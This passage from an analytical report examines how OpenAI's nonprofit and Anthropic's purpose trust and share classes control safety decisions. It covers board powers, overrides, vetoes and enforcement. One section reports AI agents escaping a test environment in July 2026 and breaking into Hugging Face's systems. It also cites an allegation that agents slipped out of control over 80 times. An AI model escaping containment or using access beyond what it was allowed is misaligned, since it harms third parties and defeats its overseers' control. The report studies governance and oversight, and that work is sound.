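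A narrower answer is to write exceptions into the lock. The Purpose Foundation would allow the sale of a steward-owned company that is close to bankruptcy, or a sale to another steward-owned company, as long as any proceeds still serve the purpose. Thomas suggests putting measures of social impact in the charter and letting investors intervene if managers miss them. This could work for a company that promises to plant a certain number of trees, but it is harder for one that promises to avoid a rare disaster, because a few years without an accident are weak evidence that it is keeping that promise.

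Precise safety rules go out of date, so it makes sense for the rules about who decides to be harder to change than the rules about what they must decide. The board could then update a safety test on its own, or with the trust's consent if the founders want a further check.

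## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015, and it has since reorganised twice to raise money. A nonprofit has controlled it throughout and still appoints every director of the operating company. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, but they had to reinstate him within five days.

### From charity to capped profit

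OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware on 8 December 2015, according to company papers (OpenAI, 2017). It was a *non-stock corporation*, so it had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Its legal purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (Not For Private Gain, *An Open Letter*). OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A charity can take donations but cannot sell investors a share of its profits, and donations could not pay for the computing power that large AI models need.

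In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary with *capped profits*. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. For example, if a first-round investor put in $10 million and their share of the profits came to $3 billion, they would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion.

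A cap also makes gambling less attractive to investors. Suppose the $10 million bought 1% of the profits. Suppose also that careful development would certainly produce $100 billion of profit, while a rushed release had a 20% chance of producing $1 trillion and an 80% chance of nothing. Without a cap, the investor would get $1 billion from caution and an average of $2 billion from rushing. With the cap, caution would still bring $1 billion, but rushing would bring an average of only $200 million, so the investor would prefer caution. Gains above the cap would go to the nonprofit, so the cap relied on the nonprofit's directors caring more about the mission than the money.

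The nonprofit's directors had a good deal of power. The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, and the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake. The nonprofit also reserved the right to decide what to do with AGI, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

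### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members (chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company) dismissed Altman as chief executive. They did not need any investor's consent, and Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Some investors considered suing, according to press reports, but they had invested under an operating agreement that put the mission first.

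OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team, along with any colleagues who wanted to join them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

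If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, which already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with little left in it.

People close to the events disagree about why the board removed Altman. Its only public explanation at the time was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, that Altman had not told the board he owned the company's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said that Altman had tried to push her off the board after she published a paper he disliked. In testimony for a later lawsuit, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

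The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, but not the full review. In the summary, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also said that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Some press reports at the time of the dismissal linked it to staff alarm about a research breakthrough, but other reports contradicted this.

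The first two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because in both the directors no longer trusted what the chief executive told them. In Toner's account, safety was one of the subjects on which they felt misled. Neither account describes directors trying to stop a particular dangerous product. Part-time directors who oversee a technical company depend heavily on its managers for information, so such distrust can be a good reason to act even if no disaster is imminent. It is also hard to explain to employees who have not seen the evidence, and the directors made little effort to do so.

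### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would hold shares and pay for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than before and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

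OpenAI's investors had already attached conditions to their money. The $6.6 billion round of October 2024 depended on a restructuring within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion round in March 2025 and could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. None of these investors could outvote the nonprofit, but OpenAI could have lost $20 billion in funding if the nonprofit had refused to restructure.

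The main obstacle was charity law. According to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, a California charity holds its assets in trust for its stated purpose, and the state's attorney general must make sure it uses them that way. Delaware's attorney general has similar responsibilities because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. An ordinary company can give up a public purpose if its board and shareholders agree, but a charity's directors must justify handing control of its main asset to investors in terms of the charity's purpose, and a public official can challenge them in court.

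Fortune reported in April 2025 that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had urged both attorneys general to intervene. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still intended to remove the profit caps. It spent the next five months negotiating the details. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations" before California agreed not to object.

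OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by a coalition that had opposed the original plan.

| Feature | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
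| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, from press reports | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Special authority over AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Over the nonprofit's management of the business | Almost none over the business | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed conditions |

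The coalition calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure. The Foundation no longer manages the company, and Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI. However, the attorneys general, who previously had only general charity law to enforce, now have specific promises that they can check one by one.

### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation holds all of the company's Class N stock. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), this gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to:

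- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create or issue other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- amend the charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The last veto applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", the kind of wording that Delaware's courts recommend. The memorandum's summary of the veto over the mission article omits those words, though the full documents may be broader. The omission probably matters little, because a merger needs the approval of a board that the Foundation appoints. Licences are a more realistic way around the vetoes. The list of vetoes does not expressly mention them, so a licence for the company's most capable model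 would need the Foundation's approval only if it counted as a sale of material assets.

The Foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N stock, so the structure constrains the company more than it constrains the Foundation. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general cannot veto these steps but could use that time to go to court.

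On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission and to ignore "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing in a public benefit corporation, but it does not require directors to put safety first. In the earlier example of a six-month delay, suppose the directors believed that an early release would bring users $600 million of benefits in better medicine or education, more than the $500 million of expected harm to outsiders. They could still conclude that releasing the model served the mission of benefiting humanity.

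Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings from different years and found that explicit references to safety had disappeared. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told the magazine that this would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The restructuring did not change the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which does not mention safety either.

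OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, which it confusingly also calls its Charter, is more specific. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any careful and like-minded project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles. Not For Private Gain points out that the commitment would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

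### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, has the most direct power over safety. It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings.

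The committee's approval right comes from a contract that OpenAI gave to the attorney general but did not publish, and the memorandum defines the committee's authority partly through an unpublished board document from September 2024. OpenAI also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", an omission that Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes in an assessment of the first ten months. Releasing a model that could help build weapons clearly counts. A military contract, or a design that keeps lonely teenagers talking to a chatbot, is harder to classify. If a decision falls outside the definition, the directors may again weigh investors' interests.

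The committee's right to information also has a weak point. Kolter receives what the company's managers share with its board, but if they do not tell the board about a problem, the memorandum does not guarantee that the committee will hear of it. The committee would then depend on managers for information, much as the board did in 2023.

### The Foundation's own financial interest

The trust in the first section's example had no claim on profit, so caution cost it no money. The Foundation, by contrast, had a 26% stake worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost it $1.3 billion. The charter bars directors from counting losses to shareholders, which include the Foundation. But a director could argue that $1.3 billion of lost grants is a loss to the mission, particularly as the Foundation funds work on diseases and on protection against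 AI's risks.

The Foundation also holds a *warrant*, a right to receive additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant will bias the Foundation towards speed, because it would receive no extra shares if the rise came a year too late. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top of the $140.2 billion in shares it already owned.

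### When investors can remove a director

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to do so, and they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27% and everybody else 47%. If votes are proportional to these stakes and the Foundation's shares do not count in a removal vote, the other shareholders have 74 votes and need 49.3 to remove a director. Microsoft has 27 of the 74 votes (36%) and can block a removal alone, because the remaining shareholders have only 47.

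Not For Private Gain assumes that the Foundation's shares do count. Removal would then take 66.7 votes out of 100. If the Foundation opposed it, removal would need nine-tenths of the outside shareholders' 74 votes, and any group with more than 7.3 votes could join the Foundation to block it.

| | Foundation's shares excluded | Foundation's shares included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes needed to remove a director | 49.3 of 74 | 66.7 of 100 |
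| Share of outside votes needed if the Foundation objects | 67% | 90% |
| Can Microsoft block removal alone? | Yes | Only with the Foundation or other shareholders |

If the Foundation's shares do not count, Microsoft loses its power to veto alone once OpenAI sells other investors new shares equal to 7% of the old total. Microsoft would then hold 27 of 81 votes, which is exactly a third, and blocking takes more than a third. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion round at a valuation of $730 billion before the investment, which implies new shares equal to about 15% of the old total. Microsoft has therefore probably lost that veto, if it ever had one. The veto was never a reliable protection for safety, since Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models and might oppose a delay as much as any other investor.

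The company had nine directors in late 2026, and investors could remove a majority in a little over a year by removing three in one year and three more the next. But the Foundation would choose all six replacements and could appoint people with the same views, so the removal right does not make OpenAI investor-controlled. It does let investors punish a director they consider too cautious, which may influence other directors.

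### How the Foundation has used its powers

The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models these were, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that when mission and financial interest conflict, the leading AI companies all favour financial interest, whatever their structure. The two delays count somewhat against that view, but a week's delay to a minor model would be much weaker evidence than a six-month delay to a major one.

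The Foundation's power over the company's board may be weaker than it appears, because the two boards have almost the same members. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the directors as largely deferring to Altman. The agreement required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

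That left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's board, those nine would be voting on their own jobs. The two independent directors would need votes from at least four of them for a majority. The memorandum requires annual training on the duties that directors owe to each board, but training can do little about a conflict that comes from sitting on both.

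Some directors also have business ties to the company. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the settlement, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run businesses that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

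The committee's members work part-time, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. In court, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation has either not asked the company for them or not insisted on getting them.

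### The containment failure of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had seen suspicious activity weeks earlier, and the company had resumed testing after a partial fix. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

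Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs or took part in any of these decisions. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation. The case also shows that the power to halt releases cannot prevent harm that occurs before a release. The committee's remit covers model development, and it can require other safeguards, but it would need to know what was happening inside the company's tests, which even the people running them did not know in July.

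OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its written policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release, gave the committee little help. The framework dated from April 2025, and in September 2026 it still did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also contained no safeguards for models with the most dangerous level of capability, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. In August, after provisionally concluding that its next model might have reached it, OpenAI said it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

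OpenAI denies that it neglects these risks. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). When Christiano joined the board, the Foundation said its governance was stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions.

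OpenAI's first annual report on its mission should make the dispute easier to judge. The settlement requires a public report at least once a year, which put the first deadline in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when the Not For Private Gain coalition completed its September assessment. The coalition asked for details of when the committee had delayed a model, what staff the committee had, and how the company had told it about incidents. The settlement requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI does not have to include those details.

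### Who can take OpenAI to court

If the Foundation's directors fail to use their powers, investors have little reason to complain and the public has no right to sue, so enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general. The directors must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior managers must be available every quarter. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions, and disputes over the agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

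In November 2026, the California Attorney General sued both the Foundation and the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that they misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state sued under two laws that apply to any business, whoever controls it, rather than for a breach of the directors' duty to consider only the mission. Such a breach might have been harder to prove, because the state would have had to show what the directors were thinking about when they decided.

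The complaint also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the regular meetings had not kept the attorney general fully informed. California seeks changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties for both defendants would total only $400,000, so the other remedies are likely to matter more.

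In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). Eight sued in October, mainly over young users (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026)). Most of these states have no say over the Foundation, but they can enforce their own consumer laws.

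Private enforcement has been less successful. Musk co-founded OpenAI, donated tens of millions of dollars to it and later started a competitor. He sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit structure and was trying to hold back a rival. In May 2026 the jury found against Musk because he had waited too long to sue, so the verdict did not settle whether the move from charity to profit-making company had broken any promise. The trial did produce Kolter's testimony about the two delays.

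A stock market listing would be the next test of the structure. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had confidentially submitted draft listing papers but had not decided on the timing. In May, a coalition of California groups had asked the attorney general to revisit the settlement before any listing, according to the Economic Security Project. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. Nothing in the settlement ends those powers or rights when the company lists, and changing the Class N rights would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to the state.

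A listing would also let many more shareholders sue over how the directors balance the company's interests. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the minimum stake for such a suit would fall from $10 billion to $2 million, the threshold for listed public benefit corporations.

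## The purpose trust at Anthropic

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI owns about a quarter of the company and is supervised by two attorneys general. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave the power to elect most of its directors to a trust that has no claim on profits and no public supervisor. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust has shared control with the founders.

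### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as a family's children, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A charitable trust benefits the public, so the state's attorney general enforces it. A *purpose trust* also has no particular beneficiaries, but its purpose need not be charitable, and the attorney general does not normally supervise it. Courts traditionally refused to recognise most such trusts because nobody could sue if the trustees ignored the purpose. Delaware allows them, and the document that creates the trust can name who may enforce it.

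Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as the company, as Morley and colleagues explained in 2023. The company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The holding period keeps out activist funds that buy shares to sue. But the trust exists largely to protect people outside the company, and they have no right to enforce it. Investors would have little reason to sue trustees for being too lax, though they could sue them for being too cautious. The company is also unlikely to sue, because its board would normally make that decision, and the trust elects most of the board.

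Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and with no financial interest in the company. It chose the first five. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trustees have since chosen new members by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Three trustees are enough to decide who joins. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The short terms make it easy to drop a trustee, whether for doing no work or for making trouble.

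### How the trust gained its majority

Anthropic created the trust's special Class T stock at the end of a financing round in 2023. The trust's right to elect directors grew in steps that depended on time and the amount of money raised. The last step, to three seats on a board of five, would come on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic had raised more than twice that sum by November 2024, so the trust probably became entitled to a majority around then or in the following months, depending on when the board made that determination.

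The trust took much longer to fill the seats. The first director it chose, software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. In February 2026 a new charter gave the trust four seats on a board of seven. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, took one of them. When Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined in April, directors the trust had chosen outnumbered the others for the first time.

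That majority lasted less than six weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty on 7 October. For at least four months, the trust's directors held only three of the six occupied seats. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had voted to release it, Amodei would have broken the tie.

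The trust has also been slow to fill its own vacancies. Two of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, left within a year. Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Christiano later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The next trustee arrived in mid-2025, more than a year after Christiano left. One of the five places was vacant again when Anthropic listed.

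An empty board seat weakens only the side that was supposed to fill it. Some delay is understandable, since good directors for a company of this kind are hard to find and may have conflicts of interest.

### The five classes of stock

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the offering's price range and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026), which implies roughly 18 billion shares. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in the public offering, according to its closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), or about 6% of the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale at the same time.

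The public could buy only one of the five classes of stock. The table follows Anthropic's registration statement and Lichtenberg's summary of it.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
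| T | One share, held by the trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The *general vote* covers most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose.

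After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Each owns more than the seven founders combined, but their Class N shares carry no general vote. These shares normally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the buyers would gain votes, but only within the 49.9% that all Class A holders share. Anthropic has also put 847 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which can give the money away but has no say over the board.

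### Why the founders' share is unusual

A founder with ordinary super-voting shares loses votes by selling or donating stock. Anthropic's founders avoid this problem because Class F carries 50.1% of the general vote, regardless of how many other shares exist or how few of them the founders own.

Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.3% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Together they own about 9% of the company but roughly 14% of the Class A stock, because Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold Class N. Class F raises the founders' share of the general vote from about 14% to about 57%, if all seven vote their own shares the same way.

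Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Class F votes. The class disappears only after the founders' company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. In the extreme case, three founders who each kept 2% of their current shares would together own 14.4 million shares, or 0.08% of Anthropic, and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the design was copied from one at the data company Palantir.

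This arrangement lets founders be generous without giving investors control of the company. It also means that the founders could one day lose almost no money from a costly delay or mistake.

Seven people share the controlling Class F vote. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to cast it, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one will not choose. If 55% of the Class A votes are in favour, 55% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the merger gets 55% of the total. In effect, the Class A holders decide. The founders therefore have a strong reason to agree before a vote, since public investors could otherwise decide the outcome.

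### Who decides what

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who gets to say no when the mission and the business conflict. The answer depends on the type of decision.

| Decision | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- |
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust, with an additional approval for one of the seats |
| Electing the other three directors | A majority of the general vote, which the founders control |
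| Merging the company or dropping its public purpose | The board, then shareholders in a general vote |
| Releasing or delaying a model | Management, under the board's supervision |
| Appointing a trustee | A majority of the trustees, after notice to a board committee |

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff recommend delaying a new model by six months, but the founders want to release it. If the trust's four directors support the delay, they can outvote the other three. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove those four, because only the trust can remove them. The founders would have to change a director's mind, persuade the trustees to replace a director, or override the trust.

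If the founders want the delay and outside investors object, the investors can do very little with their votes. The founders' three candidates would win even if every Class A holder outside the founding group voted against them. The directors who chose the delay would also have the legal protection that public benefit corporations give to such decisions.

A third possibility is that the founders and the trust's directors both favour release and the trustees disagree. The trustees cannot stop the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement expressly denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the board, and they can remove directors and elect others. But finding replacements takes time, as the 2026 vacancy showed, and even newly elected directors must use their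 own judgment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act much faster because it can halt a release directly.

One of the trust's seats requires additional approval, which could matter on a divided board. Without that seat, the trust fills three seats, the same number as the general vote. Whoever can refuse the approval may therefore be able to deny the trust a majority, at least until the two sides agree on a candidate.

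Mergers and changes to the company's purpose are harder to push through because both controllers must agree. The trust's directors can refuse to propose either, and the founders can vote them down. This protects the mission well against a hostile bidder or a fund that wants quick returns, but gives no protection if the two controllers agree. Public shareholders could all vote against dropping the public benefit purpose and still lose, unless it is a matter on which employees vote separately.

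The charter in force before the listing also entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives the trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they elected, who can vote to stop it.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a supermajority of shareholders could override the trustees, but it did not give the percentages. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, which tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued that the trust might therefore be powerless. Outsiders could not judge the arrangement without knowing the thresholds and who held the shares. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held a large fraction of the shares, they might reach the thresholds easily. Trustees who feared an override might avoid upsetting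 investors, which would weaken the trust even if shareholders never used that power.

A follow-up on AI Lab Watch, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quoted the thresholds in the charter of the time. Changing the trust's rights in the charter required one of two things:

- the approval of 85% of the general voting power, leaving out the trust's own stock and non-voting preferred stock; or
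- a set of separate approvals, which included thresholds of 50% for the earliest preferred stock (Series A) and 75% for the other voting preferred stock.

These rules were less worrying than Stein-Perlman had feared. Shares without a general vote did not count toward the 85%, however much their holders had invested. The charter also required the consent of 75% of the directors, which means four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to agree to any change that weakened the trust.

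The charter fixed the rights attached to the trust's stock, but a separate trust agreement governed the trust itself, including how trustees were chosen. Someone who could rewrite that agreement could install friendly trustees without changing the charter. Those trustees would then elect friendly directors or consent to giving up the trust's stock.

By September 2026 the trust agreement had become even more important. The charter then in force allowed Class T to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such power had to be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a related voting agreement was public on 7 October. The voting agreement was also a concern because the trust appeared to be a party to it, and it could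 in principle have bound the trust to elect particular people.

The listing then changed who could use the override. In June 2026, Fortune (2026), following the paper by Fried and Reiter, described the override as letting a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the trust. That was fair while the company was private and its investors held much of the vote. Since the listing, shareholders other than the founders have had about 43% of the general vote, so they could not win even a simple majority by themselves.

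The share classes fit Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. The founders control the general vote, and Class E shares let employees vote on a short list of matters, which Popular AI calls "specified protections". Business Standard had reported in September that employee shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

If the old 85% threshold had been restored, the founders, with 57% of the general vote, would have needed another 28 points, or about two-thirds of the remaining votes. Public investors would then have had a real chance to protect the trust from the founders, but also to bargain for something in return. Under Mowshowitz's reading, the employees have that role instead, and how well they can perform it depends on how large a majority the charter requires from them.

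Employees have some advantages as a safeguard, since they know far more than an outside shareholder about what the company is building, and many joined because of its mission. But they tend to own ordinary stock, so a delay that lowered the share price would cost them money. In the one large test of staff loyalty at an AI developer, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all the staff sided with him against the board. If Anthropic's trustees ever came into conflict with a popular founder, its employees might well support the founder, and they would have a formal vote as well as the option of leaving.

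The position will change again when the founders go and Class F lapses. Class A holders will then have the whole general vote and elect three directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, since it will still elect the other four and its share does not expire. However, if the override still depends on the general vote, public investors will take over the founders' part in it. The trust would then face fewer rivals on the board, but the group able to end it might be less sympathetic.

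### The case for allowing an override

An override guards against entrenched trustees, and its defenders add that investors are more willing to fund an untested arrangement if there is some way to end it. Morley and colleagues also defended the plan to raise the required supermajority over time. At first the trust would have little power and the company little experience with it, so mistakes would do little harm and changes would be useful. Later the stakes would be higher and there should be less need for changes.

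This is a good argument for an override at a young company that needs money, but the listing is some reason to doubt that investors must hold the override themselves. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and private sale, after fees. The shares sold above the expected price range, although the buyers could not remove the founders, elect a majority of the board or end the trust. The Irish Times noted that the listing would make Anthropic the most valuable public benefit corporation.

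Investors may have accepted these terms because they trusted the founders to step in if the trustees behaved badly, and because the company was in very high demand. Neither reason would help a less sought-after developer, or Anthropic itself if it fell behind, persuade investors to accept similar terms. Anthropic's early investors took a bigger risk on the design, and would plausibly have refused to fund the company if nobody could undo the trust.

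The argument is weaker for a founder-held override. A trust exists partly because the founders' judgment might fail or their successors might care less about safety. If the founders can remove the trust with their employees' help, it can still check outside investors and a divided management team, but it is a much weaker check on founders whose employees support them.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the fields in which the trustees are supposed to have expertise. Lichtenberg's account shows that the four trustees in office at the time of the listing came mainly from other fields. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, used to chair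 the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard physicist and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security.

Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its choice of directors supports that view. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have all been senior business executives, and an ordinary company preparing to go public might have picked similar people.

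There is a reasonable case for such choices. The trustees' main task is to find directors who are independent and hard to mislead, and a former central banker may be better at that than a machine learning specialist. A physicist with national security experience can also follow a technical argument about risk. Still, the most difficult decisions will probably depend on disputed evidence about what a model can do. If neither the trustees nor their directors can weigh that evidence, they will rely on Anthropic's staff, who report to the founders, to explain it. OpenAI's board depended on management in the same way in 2023. One trustee and one director with a background in AI safety research would reduce the problem considerably, and the trust had a vacancy for such a trustee.

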